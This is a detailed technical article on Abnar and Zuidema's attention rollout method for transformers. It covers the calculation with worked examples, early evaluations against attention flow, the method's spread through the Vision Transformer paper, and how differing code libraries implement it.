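# The uptake of Samira Abnar's attention rollout in vision transformers and interpretability tools

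## What attention rollout computes

Attention rollout estimates how much each piece of a transformer's input feeds into the model's output. It uses only the model's attention weights, the numbers that set how much each piece of the input draws on the others. Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema introduced it for language models in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), along with a companion method called attention flow. A few months later, the Vision Transformer paper used rollout to draw its attention maps, and rollout is now best known for heatmaps laid over photographs.

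### Tokens, layers and attention weights

A transformer is a neural network that processes a list of tokens. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), which introduced the Vision Transformer, cut each image into a grid of square patches and treated each patch as a token. A 224-by-224-pixel image cut into 16-by-16-pixel patches gives a 14-by-14 grid, or 196 tokens. The network turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 in the smallest Vision Transformer and 32 in the largest.

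Each layer computes a new vector for every token. It applies a learned transformation to the vectors of all tokens in the layer below, then takes a weighted average of the results for each token. The weights, called attention weights, are never negative and sum to one for each token. They form a square matrix W, in which the entry in row i and column j is the weight of token j in the average for token i. A layer runs several such calculations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrix. The layer then adds its input back to the result through a residual connection, so part of each token passes through unchanged. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately.

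The classifier takes a single vector, but the image is represented by 196, one for each patch. The Vision Transformer therefore adds an extra token, called CLS, to the front of the list, as the language model BERT did before it. This token does not represent any patch or word, and its vector after the last layer goes to the classifier. We can therefore find which patches contributed to the classification by finding which ones contributed to the final CLS vector.

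### Attention to mixtures

Raw attention means treating a single layer's attention weights as importance scores, such as those in the CLS row of the last layer's attention matrix. This is unreliable in models with more than one layer, because the last layer averages over vectors from the layer below, and each of those vectors already mixes information from several words or patches.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured the blending in the 12-layer version of BERT. They used gradients to estimate how much of a token's vector came from the input word at the same position. The median share was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the top two layers, some other word contributed more than the token's own word for 30% of tokens. A large attention weight on the seventh position near the top of BERT therefore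 applies to a mixture of words, and the seventh word typically contributes little more than a tenth of it.

Individual words can often still be identified after this blending. Brunner and colleagues trained a linear map from the last layer's vectors back to the inputs, and it recovered the right word 93% of the time. Raw attention in a high layer may therefore still carry some information about individual words, but it can't simply be read as attention to those words.

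Abnar and Zuidema studied a small model trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. Given "the key to the cabinets", such a model has to use "key" and ignore "cabinets". Its attention weights showed distinct patterns in the first couple of layers and then flattened out, and in the upper layers the CLS row was almost uniform. Since the model still got the answer right, it had picked out the information it needed in lower layers. The upper layers attend to mixtures of input tokens, so Abnar and Zuidema wanted to trace the weights of every layer back to the input and so estimate attention to the tokens themselves.

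### The calculation

For an image classifier the full procedure is short. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026), a paper on training vision transformers towards human patterns of attention, describes it in the form now common for pictures:

1. Run the image through the model and keep the attention matrices of all heads in all layers.
2. In each layer, average the heads into one matrix W.
3. Mix that matrix with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere: A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
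4. Multiply the mixed matrices from the first layer to the last, with each later layer on the left: R = A(L) × … × A(2) × A(1).
5. Take the CLS row of R and keep its 196 patch entries.
6. Reshape them into the 14 by 14 grid, enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels by bilinear interpolation, and rescale the values to run from 0 to 1.

The last step is only for display. It makes the map look smoother than the underlying result, which has one number per patch.

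The identity matrix stands for the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema reasoned that if V holds the token vectors, a layer with a residual connection outputs V + WV, which equals (W + I)V. The rows of W + I sum to two, so they halved the matrix to make each row sum to one. This fixes the balance between what a token keeps and what it takes in from others at one to one in every layer of every model. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà, 2022) lists this equal split as a drawback of the method. The split is plainly wrong for some models. For example, DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, multiplies both branches by learned factors.

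Averaging the heads is also a simplification, and Abnar and Zuidema presented it as one. To analyze a single head, one can multiply its matrix by the rollout of all the layers below. This still requires pooling the heads in those lower layers, because the feed-forward network mixes their outputs before they reach the next layer.

Attention rollout multiplies the matrices because it treats the model as a graph, with a node for every token at every layer and an edge for every entry of A. Suppose each entry is the proportion of information that passes along its edge. The proportion that passes along a whole path is then the product of the entries on its edges, and where several paths join the same two nodes, their contributions add. In a two-layer model, each path from an input token j to the final CLS vector runs through one token k in the middle, so the total is the sum over k of A(2)[CLS,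 k] × A(1)[k, j]. This sum is the [CLS, j] entry of the matrix product A(2)A(1). With 197 tokens and 12 layers, more than 10^25 paths connect each input token to the final CLS vector, and eleven matrix multiplications add up all of them.

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) formalize the construction in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. Each matrix A has non-negative entries and rows that sum to one, and a product of such matrices has the same property. The entries in the CLS row of R therefore sum to one, and one can read them as percentages assigned to the input tokens.

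The rows of a product of matrices like these can also become more alike as layers are added. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which is half the summed absolute difference between the two most dissimilar rows of a matrix. It is 0 when all rows are the same and 1 when two rows have nothing in common. For the 24-layer DINOv2 model, the rollout averaged over 512 images had a coefficient of 0.0022. Taken literally, this would mean that every token ends up with nearly the same blend of the image. Yet the model's patch vectors are good enough for labelling individual pixels and estimating depth, which would be impossible if the patches had become interchangeable. Rola concludes that the patches must stay distinct because of what rollout omits: the learned transformations of the vectors, the feed-forward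 networks, the normalisation steps and the true weight of the residual connection. Biccari and colleagues are aware of these omissions, so they use rollout to diagnose how attention propagates and do not call it a faithful attribution of the model's output.

### A worked example

Suppose a model has two layers and three tokens (CLS and two patches, p1 and p2). Its head-averaged attention weights in layer 1 are as follows.

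| Layer 1, row for | CLS | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLS | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| p1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| p2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

In layer 2 only the CLS row matters for the final map, and it is (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). Raw attention would give p2 three times the weight of p1.

Mixing in the identity matrix halves every entry and adds 0.5 on the diagonal. The layer 1 rows become (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) for CLS, (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) for p1 and (0.05, 0.2, 0.75) for p2. The layer 2 CLS row becomes (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). Three paths now lead from p1 to the final CLS vector:

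- through CLS, 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15
- through p1 itself, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09
- through p2, 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06

The terms for p1 add up to 0.30. Those for p2 add up to 0.09 + 0.005 + 0.225 = 0.32, and CLS keeps the remaining 0.38. p2's lead over p1 has almost disappeared because both CLS and p2 took in a good deal of p1 in layer 1.

Multiplying the raw weights without the identity matrix gives (0.12, 0.50, 0.38), which puts p1 well ahead. This reverses the order of the two patches, although the model's attention weights are unchanged. A programmer who literally follows a description of rollout that mentions only averaging and multiplying, such as the brief one in the Vision Transformer paper's appendix, can therefore produce a different map.

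| CLS row | CLS | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Rollout | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Product without the identity matrix | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Attention flow | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

### Attention flow

The bottom row of the table comes from the companion method, attention flow, which keeps the same graph and adjusted weights but treats each weight as a capacity. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) defines a flow network in the standard way, as a directed graph with a source, a sink and a capacity on each edge. A flow assigns a number to every edge so that no edge carries more than its capacity and, at every node other than the source and the sink, as much flows out as flows in. The maximum flow is the largest total that can get from source to sink. To score an input token, Abnar and Zuidema compute the maximum flow between it and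 the final CLS node.

Attention flow treats attention weights as edge capacities, so a path contributes its smallest weight rather than the product of its weights. In the example, p1 receives 0.25 through CLS, 0.10 through itself and 0.20 through p2, for a total of 0.55. The amounts for p2 are 0.15, 0.05 and 0.30, for a total of 0.50. Flow therefore ranks p1 first, while rollout ranks p2 first. The scores sum to more than one because each token's score comes from a separate flow problem. The path amounts can simply be added here only because the paths share no edges. In deeper models paths do share edges, so calculating flow requires a maximum-flow algorithm, which takes much more computation.

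Some later versions solve for all tokens at once in a single network. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht (2025) showed in *Generalized Attention Flow* that such a network often has many flows with the same maximum total. The scores of individual tokens then depend on which of these flows the algorithm returns.

### The tests of 2020

Abnar and Zuidema evaluated both methods on the verb-number task, using 2,000 test sentences and a text transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads that they had trained to an accuracy of 0.96. They obtained two independent rankings of the tokens in each sentence by importance. For the first, called blank-out, they replaced one token at a time with a placeholder for an unknown word and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. For the second, they used the gradients of the output with respect to the input. They then computed the rank correlation between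 these scores and the CLS row under each attention method, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Mean rank correlation | Blank-out, layer 1 | Blank-out, layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Gradients, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.61 |

At layer 6, which feeds the classifier, rollout and flow agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. Their advantage is smaller when compared against gradients, where flow does better than rollout. The scores at that layer vary widely between sentences, with standard deviations from 0.22 to 0.39.

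The layer 1 columns show that raw attention in the first layer, where the tokens have not yet mixed, scored 0.69 and 0.53, nearly the same as rollout's final scores. On this task, reading the first layer's weights would have worked about as well as multiplying the weights of all six layers. The experiment does show that rollout improves on raw attention from the last layer.

Correlations with input gradients were much weaker in a second model, DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT. On 100 sentences from a sentiment task, none of the three methods had a correlation above 0.14 at any reported layer. At layer 6, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Abnar and Zuidema called the correlations very low and the improvement slight.

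They also looked at how BERT fills in a hidden pronoun. In "The author talked to Sara about … book", they compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" and checked whether the hidden position drew more on "author" or on "Sara". Rollout and flow both agreed with the model's choice, while raw attention in the final layer did not. In "Mary convinced John of … love", only flow agreed with it. Two sentences are at best an illustration, but the second shows rollout pointing to the wrong person in the paper that introduced it.

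Ferrando and colleagues later returned to the verb-number data with a version of BERT. They deleted the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the average fall in the probability of the predicted answer, where a bigger fall means a better ranking. Deleting rollout's tokens produced a fall of 0.108, against 0.279 to 0.317 for five gradient-based methods. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran a similar masking test on five text datasets. Rollout did worse than raw attention on four of them, and flow did better than rollout on four. The 2020 judgement that flow is more reliable than rollout has held up reasonably well, but rollout's advantage over raw attention seems to depend on the model and the task.

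Abnar and Zuidema wrote that equating attention with explanation is wrong, though attention can suggest plausible interpretations. They asked for caution because their methods rest on "many simplifying assumptions", and offered the new weights as a diagnostic tool for visualization and debugging. Their analysis covered only encoders, transformers in which every token can draw on every other. In a decoder, the type used in text generators such as GPT-2, a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it, so weight accumulates at the start of the text and both methods are biased towards the opening words. They advised correcting for this before applying either method to a decoder. They gave no such advice about images because they tested only text models.

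## From the Vision Transformer paper to a widely cited method

Abnar and Zuidema posted their preprint on 2 May 2020 and filed it under machine learning, artificial intelligence and language processing, but not computer vision. However, they described their ideas as independent of task and architecture, and expected them to work in any model with self-attention. That October, Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied rollout to photographs. Their paper covers the resulting maps in one sentence of the main text, two figures and a three-sentence note in the appendix.

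### The maps and what they show

The sentence comes at the end of a short section on the model's internals, most of which reports measurements. For example, the team calculated how far across the image each attention head reaches, averaged over 128 images. Some heads already covered most of the image in the lowest layers, while others stayed local. The team reported no such measurements for the maps. It pointed to a figure of examples to support its conclusion that the model attends to image regions that are "semantically relevant for classification".

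"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" labels those examples "representative", so a reader may suspect that they are the best ones, but a larger figure in the appendix shows a random selection.

The appendix note (D.8 in the revised version of June 2021, D.7 in the first) names attention rollout as the method. It describes averaging the attention weights of ViT-L/16 across all heads and then multiplying the matrices of all layers, to account for the mixing of attention across tokens. ViT-L/16, the middle of the paper's three model sizes, has 24 layers of 16 heads each, so every map combines 384 attention matrices.

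The note does not identify which training run produced the maps, so anyone trying to reproduce the figures has to guess which model to load. The team pre-trained ViT-L/16 on three datasets, and in one comparison its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard image-classification benchmark, ranged from 76.5% to 87.1% depending on the dataset.

The figures show where the attention weights lead when traced back to the image. They don't include a score, a map from any other method (not even the raw attention of the last layer), or a test in which the team removed the highlighted patches and checked whether the prediction changed. The conclusion therefore rests on looking at the maps. In a photograph with one prominent subject, the viewer already knows which region ought to matter, so a map that highlights the subject will look right whether or not the model relied on that region. Abnar and Zuidema had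 at least compared their text scores with the effect of blanking out words.

### The missing identity matrix

The appendix note doesn't mention the identity matrix. In the worked example above, leaving it out reversed the order of two patches.

The Vision Transformer team probably did include the residual connections. They cite the method by name, mention no changes to it, and begin their description with "Briefly", which suggests a summary. But the description fits a program that multiplied the bare attention weights equally well, and the paper doesn't specify which they used. Its footnote on the public code repository mentions fine-tuning code and pre-trained models, but not code for the figures. Later tutorials, such as Gosthipaty and Paul's *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* (2022), repeated the short description and its ambiguity.

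### From one paper to the other

Neither paper explains how a method for analysing sentences ended up in a paper about images. The one documented link is Mostafa Dehghani, whom Abnar and Zuidema thank for feedback on their work and who is one of the Vision Transformer paper's twelve authors. They also cite an earlier paper by Dehghani, Jakob Uszkoreit and others as an example of attention visualization, and Uszkoreit is also a Vision Transformer author. So at least one member of the Vision Transformer team knew about rollout early on. This makes it plausible that the method reached the team through personal contact, but it doesn't establish who proposed it or whether the team considered alternatives.

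*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) discussed the new use before the end of the year. Chefer, Gur and Wolf objected that rollout assumes attention combines linearly from layer to layer, often highlights irrelevant tokens, and can't distinguish evidence for a decision from evidence against it. They wrote that the method "was already applied by others" despite these shortcomings, but cited only the Vision Transformer paper. They also pointed out that raw attention was the only other way of assigning relevance that Abnar and Zuidema had compared with rollout.

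Chefer and colleagues' formula for rollout includes the identity matrix but does not halve the sum. It multiplies the matrices I + W, where W is a layer's head-averaged attention. Each of these is twice Abnar and Zuidema's matrix, so for a 12-layer model every entry of the product is 2^12, or 4,096, times larger. Rescaling the map for display removes this factor, so the picture is the same.

They criticised rollout and beat it in their tests, but their own method kept its basic structure. They replaced the plain average of the heads with an average weighted by gradients and relevance scores for a chosen class, and discarded the negative values. They then added the identity matrix and multiplied the layers, as rollout does.

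### Counting citations

AmsterdamNLP, a language-processing group in Amsterdam, wrote on its web page *Attention Flow* that the rollout paper had received more than 250 citations in two years. The page has no date and doesn't name the index behind the figure. Two years after the paper's publication would be roughly mid-2022, by which time the paper was clearly well known. The count is a poor starting point for a growth curve, though, because a later total from Google Scholar, Semantic Scholar or OpenAlex could differ for reasons unrelated to growth.

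Citation counts for the attention rollout paper differ between indexes partly because the work has two records, each with its own identifier. One is for the preprint, dated 2 May 2020 and revised on 31 May, and the other is for the version that Abnar and Zuidema published in the proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics that July. An index that merges the records reports one total. An index that keeps them apart splits the citations between two entries, and a reader who finds only one of them sees too low a number. The reference in the Vision Transformer paper gives the authors, the title and "In ACL, 2020", with no identifier, so an index has to work out from the title which record it belongs to. Indexes also differ in whether they cover theses and preprints, and in how they treat a citing paper that has several versions.

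None of these totals separates vision from language. A count for the rollout paper also includes papers that cite it only for attention flow, and it misses authors who learned about rollout from the Vision Transformer paper and cited only that. Wizwand, a website that collects benchmark results, links 83 results to Abnar and Zuidema's paper. These include tests of how well a method locates objects in ImageNet photographs, but also tests of how well it converts MRI scans into CT scans, which rollout cannot do.

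### What a citation can mean

A paper that cites rollout may depend on it for the whole study. In *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, published in April 2026, Ethan Knights used rollout both to train a model and to measure the result. Knights fine-tuned a 12-layer Vision Transformer so that its rollout maps would resemble maps of where people look. The human maps came from SALICON, a dataset of 10,000 training and 5,000 validation photographs in which mouse clicks stand in for eye fixations.

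Knights chose rollout because it follows attention through all the layers and their residual connections, and implemented it so that gradients could pass through the calculation. The training loss gave equal weight to the divergence between the rollout map and the human map, and to the squared distance between the model's final CLS vector and that of an untouched copy. Training could change only the attention layers, which hold about a third of the parameters. A control model went through the same training with the human maps shuffled, so that each photograph came with a map made for a different photograph.

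The tuned model's maps agreed with the human maps more closely than those of the original or the control on all five of the study's measures. Knights then checked for three habits of human viewing: preferring people and animals to inanimate things, preferring small objects to large ones, and concentrating on a few places. The last was measured by entropy, which is lower for more concentrated maps.

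| | Animate minus inanimate | Small minus large | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human viewers | +0.077 | +0.030 | 14.99 |
| Original model | +0.021 | −0.007 | 15.42 |
| Control, shuffled maps | +0.025 | −0.0004 | 15.41 |
| Tuned model | +0.029 | +0.009 | 15.38 |

The first two columns give differences in attention per unit of area. Training reversed the model's slight preference for large objects, but left it well short of human viewers on every measure. An even map of 224 by 224 pixels has an entropy of 15.61 bits, so the original model's rollout maps were close to even. Training closed only about a tenth of the entropy gap between those maps and the human ones.

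Knights argued that the result was not circular, because the loss contained no reference to animals or object size and copying alone would not easily explain a reversed preference. I'm wary of the second argument.

The human maps already contain the preference for small objects, so a model trained to match them would learn some of that preference without any deeper change. The shuffled control rules out a generic effect of training on human maps, but it doesn't rule out that the model learned the preference from the maps themselves.

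Accuracy on ImageNet stayed the same, with a Bayes factor of 222 in favour of no difference. Knights took this to mean that attention can be made more human-like without hurting performance. But half of the loss kept the final CLS vector, which is all the classifier receives, close to its original value, so the experiment also shows that training can change a rollout map while the predictions stay the same. The model may have reached the same answers by attending to different places, or the map may have changed in ways that had little effect on the answers. The alignment and bias scores for the Vision Transformers all come from their rollout maps, so they can't distinguish between these possibilities.

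Knights repeated the procedure on a ResNet-50, an older type of image network without attention layers, but it failed. The maps became less human-like and accuracy fell from 80.3% to 68.7%. Rollout needs attention weights, so Knights had to switch to Grad-CAM, which builds its maps from gradients, and also changed the learning rate and the weighting of the loss. The comparison between the two networks is therefore partly a comparison between rollout and Grad-CAM.

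Other papers that cite rollout rely much less on its maps. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's 2025 comparison on text, described above, scored rollout as a baseline against newer methods. Such a paper adds to the citation count even when rollout does badly in it.

Papers that propose variants of rollout cite it because they build on it. *GMAR* (2025) changes how rollout averages the heads, on the grounds that the ordinary method may misrepresent how much each head contributes. It uses gradients to score each head's importance, normalizes the scores, weights the attention by them and then rolls out the layers as usual. Biccari and colleagues kept the calculation and applied it to transformers that process tables of data.

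Other papers mention rollout only in passing. *SkipPLUS* (2024), a workshop paper on explaining vision transformers, cites it in one sentence, as one of five works that try to account for more of the transformer block than its attention weights. A citation index counts that mention the same as Knights's study, which could not have been done without rollout.

Citation counts also miss use in software. The programmers of InterpretDL, a library of interpretation methods, adapted their rollout code from Abnar's repository and credited it in a comment, which an index of papers would not normally include. Such an index also would not show how often people run that code or the rollout code in PyHealth, a library for health data.

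Finding out how people use rollout would require reading the citing papers and recording what each one did with it. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) comes closest to this. It is a systematic review of research from January 2020 to early 2024 on explaining models that combine several kinds of input, such as images and text. Attention-based techniques were the most common kind of explanation in that research. This category is much wider than rollout and includes plain readings of raw attention, so the finding is evidence that attention maps are popular in general, but it doesn't give rollout's share.

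## Code, tutorials and the reasons rollout became a default

A method is a default when people use it without justifying the choice. For example, *V-JEPA / I-JEPA*, a demo on the model-hosting site Hugging Face, draws a rollout heatmap for any image a visitor uploads. Its description presents the map as revealing the model's "learned spatial reasoning" and gives no reason for choosing rollout. I-JEPA has no CLS token, so the programmer must have used something else to reduce the rollout matrix to a single map, but the description doesn't mention what.

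Defaults like this often spread through copied code. Programmers credited each other often enough that part of rollout's spread can be traced.

### From a notebook to a tutorial

GitHub user jeonsworld implemented the Vision Transformer in the widely used PyTorch library and included a notebook that draws attention maps. jo1jun credits that notebook for the code that draws attention maps of handwritten digits in *Vision_Transformer*, a separate implementation. Jeon wrote *Attention Rollout Visualization* to explain the maps in the Vision Transformer paper's appendix, and ended by pointing readers to the same notebook.

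The most visible adaptation is Gosthipaty and Paul's April 2022 tutorial on the official site of Keras, a library for building neural networks. They quoted the Vision Transformer paper's short description of rollout, credited the notebook and modified its code to fit their models. They also set up a Hugging Face demo, probing-vits' *attention-rollout* (2022), where people could try the method on their own pictures. They wrote in the project's repository that they had only implemented existing methods. The project won a TensorFlow community award that May and a Google open-source prize in June.

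One comment in the tutorial's code uses Abnar and Zuidema's own wording, "we add an identity matrix to the attention matrix and re-normalize the weights". Another, "Recursively multiply the weight matrices", is close to the wording of the Vision Transformer paper's appendix. A GitHub user called zlapp published a function with the same comments for timm, a library of image models, so that function probably has the same origin.

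Gosthipaty and Paul printed the appendix's description, which omits the identity matrix, directly above code that includes the matrix. Readers who ran the function therefore accounted for the residual connections.

### The Keras function, step by step

The function follows the calculation set out earlier. It takes a photograph, the attention weights from every layer and the type of model. The tutorial's main example has 12 layers, 12 heads and 197 tokens. The function averages the heads, adds the identity matrix and divides every row by its sum, which is always two.

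It then multiplies the matrices layer by layer and stores each result in an array, whose last entry is the complete rollout. It keeps only the patch values from that entry's CLS row. For distilled DeiT models, which have a second extra token, it also drops that token's value.

To draw the map, the code divides the patch values by the largest one, enlarges their grid to the size of the photograph, and multiplies each pixel by the matching value. The picture is dark wherever the rollout value is low.

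The function stacks the layers in input order, which affects the result because matrix multiplication depends on order. If the input lists layer 10 before layer 2, as an alphabetical list would, the map will be wrong and no error message will appear. The tutorial's separate function for raw attention sorts the layers by number first.

Dividing by the largest value also keeps the picture's contrast low when patch values are close together. If they ranged from 0.004 to 0.005, the darkest patch would still have 80% of its original brightness. Knights's procedure, described earlier, rescales values from 0 to 1, so it would give that patch a value of 0 and make the same result look much more selective.

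### Other ways of combining the heads

The Keras page also links to Jacob Gildenblat's *Explainability for Vision Transformers (in PyTorch)*, a repository usually known as vit-explain. It can combine the attention heads by taking their mean, minimum or maximum. It also has a discard ratio, which controls how many of the weakest attention weights in each layer are set to zero. Gildenblat wrote that the minimum, or the maximum together with discarding, seems to work better than the mean, and supported this with a handful of example images.

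Suppose a layer has two heads, whose CLS rows are as follows.

| CLS row | CLS | p1 | p2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Head 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.05 |

The mean gives p1 slightly more weight than p2, the maximum gives p2 more, and the minimum gives p1 six times the weight of p2. The choice also changes the residual connection's share, because the maximum row sums to 1.55 and the minimum row to 0.45. If a program adds the identity matrix and then rescales the row to sum to one, the residual connection gets 39% of the total under the maximum and 69% under the minimum, compared with 50% under the mean.

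Discarding weights can change the map just as much. Gildenblat's example uses a discard ratio of 0.9. In a model with 197 tokens, this leaves about 3,900 of the 38,809 weights in each layer, or an average of 20 per token. The cut applies to the whole matrix, so a token with concentrated attention keeps its strongest weights, while one that spreads its attention evenly may lose all of them and keep only the residual connection in that layer.

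Vit-explain also has a class-specific version. It multiplies the attention weights by the gradient of the chosen class's score, averages the heads and removes negative values. Gildenblat added it because knowing where a network attended doesn't tell us whether it used those places to classify the image. If the user doesn't choose a class, the program runs plain rollout.

### Different calculations with the same name

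Orobix adopted these options in quadra, its library for training image models. By default, the rollout class in Orobix's *vit_explainability* averages the heads, discards 90% of the attention weights and uses only four layers. The stated reason for using four layers is the load on the graphics processor. In a 12-layer model, they are the 7th, 8th, 11th and 12th. The calculation therefore traces attention back only to the vectors entering the seventh layer and treats them as the original patches, even though they already mix information from many patches and rollout was meant to account for that mixing.

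The quadra code also appears to rescale incorrectly. It should divide each row by its own sum, but it divides each column by the sum of the row with the same number. This makes no difference if every row sums to one. But if all of a patch's own attention weights are discarded, its row sums to 0.5, so the code doubles every other token's attention weight on that patch.

Towhee, a library for processing images, text and other data, has an option called "rollout" that multiplies relevance scores instead of attention weights. Its programmers disabled the lines of code that rescale the rows. Rows of relevance scores can have different sums, so without rescaling, the ranking of patches can change. For attention weights, omitting it would change only the scale of the final map, as with Chefer and colleagues' formula.

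| Code | Combining heads | Weights discarded | Layers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gosthipaty and Paul | Mean | None | All |
| InterpretDL | Mean | None | All, unless the user sets a later start |
| PyHealth | Mean | None | All |
| Gildenblat | Mean, minimum or maximum | User's choice | All |
| Orobix | Mean by default | 90% by default | Four by default |

The first three should produce the same ranking of tokens from the same attention weights, but the last two may not. The name "attention rollout" alone is therefore not enough for readers to reproduce a paper's maps, and the paper should also name the code and the settings.

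### Demos for text models

The use of rollout on text spread partly through its inventors' own university. An AmsterdamNLP article by Abnar explains both rollout and flow and links to a notebook with more examples. The group also runs a sentiment classification demo, *attention-rollout*, which shows rollout beside a gradient-weighted version and a third method based only on gradients. Martijn van Beers later added the plain version to the demo's code in a change labelled "Add 'classic' rollout".

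The sentiment demo prints a warning above its results that such methods give only a very limited form of explanation, that even the best often disagree, and that users should treat the results as initial hypotheses to explore with other methods. The Keras tutorial has no comparable warning and concludes from its example that the model focuses on the important parts of the image.

A second demo, amsterdamNLP's *CLIP-attention-rollout*, was made for a University of Amsterdam course on interpretability. It applies rollout to CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its makers thanked Zuidema and cited Abnar's article. By September 2025, both this demo and the Keras authors' rollout demo showed runtime errors. The sentiment demo was still working that August.

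### Libraries that include rollout in 2026

PyHealth is the clearest example of a maintained library that includes rollout. PyHealth (2026) released version 2.0 in January, and its documentation included the method by July. It describes rollout as the "standard baseline" for gradient-based attention methods. Its implementation follows the original formula and accepts only the mean for combining heads.

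The documentation also recommends rollout for finding out which medical codes "drove a particular prediction", although it notes that the scores don't depend on the predicted class. The function accepts a class as input but ignores it, so a user who requests maps for a diagnosis and for its absence will get the same map twice.

Rollout also appears in the documentation of InterpretDL, quadra and OpenXAIProject's explanation library PnPXAI, and in *AttentionRollout*, part of txv, a small library for vision transformers. These pages show that the code exists, but not that anyone still maintains it.

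### Does simplicity explain the popularity?

Rollout is easy to use because it needs only one run of the model, with no gradients or training. Nine lines of the Keras function cover everything from averaging the heads to multiplying the layers.

The best evidence that ease of computation mattered is that attention flow was less widely adopted, even though it came from the same paper, used the same attention weights, and matched or beat rollout on most of the paper's tests. Abnar and Zuidema gave its running time as O(d²n⁴), compared with O(dn²) for rollout, where d is the number of layers and n the number of tokens. Ignoring constant factors, the ratio between them is dn², or about 930,000 for a model with 24 layers and 197 tokens.

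The ratio is smaller for rollout as programmers usually write it. Rollout takes O(dn²) steps if a program starts with the CLS row of the last layer and multiplies that single row by each earlier matrix. The Keras and PyHealth code multiplies whole matrices, which takes O(dn³) steps and reduces the ratio to dn, or about 4,700. There is little reason to optimize this, because multiplying whole matrices for ViT-L/16 takes about 180 million multiplications, while running the model takes roughly 60 billion.

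Flow's computational demands put people off. Chefer and colleagues left it out of their experiments "for computational reasons" and tested rollout. Gildenblat's repository lists flow as work in progress. Flow was still known, as tutorials such as the one by the research group CREATIS-MYRIAD (2022) explained both methods. But once the first comparisons included rollout but not flow, later researchers had a reason to include rollout too, if only to make their results comparable with earlier ones.

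Raw attention is simpler than rollout because it needs no multiplication, so simplicity can't explain why people chose rollout over it. Raw attention is also popular. *SkipPLUS* notes that early work used the last layer's weights as the explanation, and Chefer (2021), in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, wrote that most attempts to explain transformers used attention maps directly. Gosthipaty and Paul made a demo for each method. The raw attention demo, probing-vits' *attention-heat-maps*, had 16 likes and the rollout demo, probing-vits' *attention-rollout*, had 6, though these numbers are too small to prove much.

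The Vision Transformer paper's example probably explains more of rollout's popularity among people working with images. In the Keras tutorial, Gosthipaty and Paul cover both the original Vision Transformer and DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. They used rollout for the Vision Transformer and noted that the model's creators had done so. For DINO, they used raw attention from the last layer, with code adapted from DINO's own repository. In both cases they followed the people who had introduced the model, though they also said that pairing DINO with raw attention produced better heatmaps.

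Ready-to-use code made the example easy to follow, and even the software for a competing method, by Chefer and colleagues, included rollout. Its README, as Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, describes the last of three steps as "Layer aggregation with rollout".

The look of the maps matters too. Abnar and Zuidema found that rollout gave more focused patterns than flow, which spread its weight over a group of the most attended tokens. They didn't think this made rollout more accurate, and Abnar even suggests in her article that the exaggerated differences could be a source of error. But a focused map is more appealing when laid over a photograph, and people have often judged rollout by such pictures. Gosthipaty and Paul used them to decide that DeiT had the "best rollout plot", and Gildenblat compared ways of combining heads on example images. If people keep the settings that produce convincing maps,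 their published maps will tend to look convincing even when they misrepresent the model.

That rollout needs little compute is therefore a good explanation for its lead over flow, and it probably helped against methods that need gradients. The Vision Transformer paper's example and the code that followed are a better explanation for why people working with images chose rollout over raw attention. Credits in tutorials and repositories support this explanation for programmers, but researchers rarely record why they chose a visualization, so it's harder to say how far the same reasons apply to published papers.

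### Where rollout is difficult to use

Rollout needs the attention weights of every layer, and many libraries don't return them. The Vision Transformer in torchvision, PyTorch's image library, sets its attention layers to return only their outputs. Newer software often uses fused attention, which saves memory by computing the weighted averages without storing the full weight matrices that rollout multiplies.

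One way to get the attention weights is to turn fused attention off. Another is to recompute them, as zlapp's function does by intercepting the input to each attention layer and repeating the first part of its calculation. Quadra and InterpretDL instead collect the weights from a component called "attn_drop", through which they pass in timm's ordinary attention layers. Timm's fused version bypasses that component, so neither tool can collect weights when fused attention is on. InterpretDL also assumes a 14-by-14 grid of patches. A model that takes 384-pixel images with 16-pixel patches has a 24-by-24 grid, so a programmer would have to change the code to use it.

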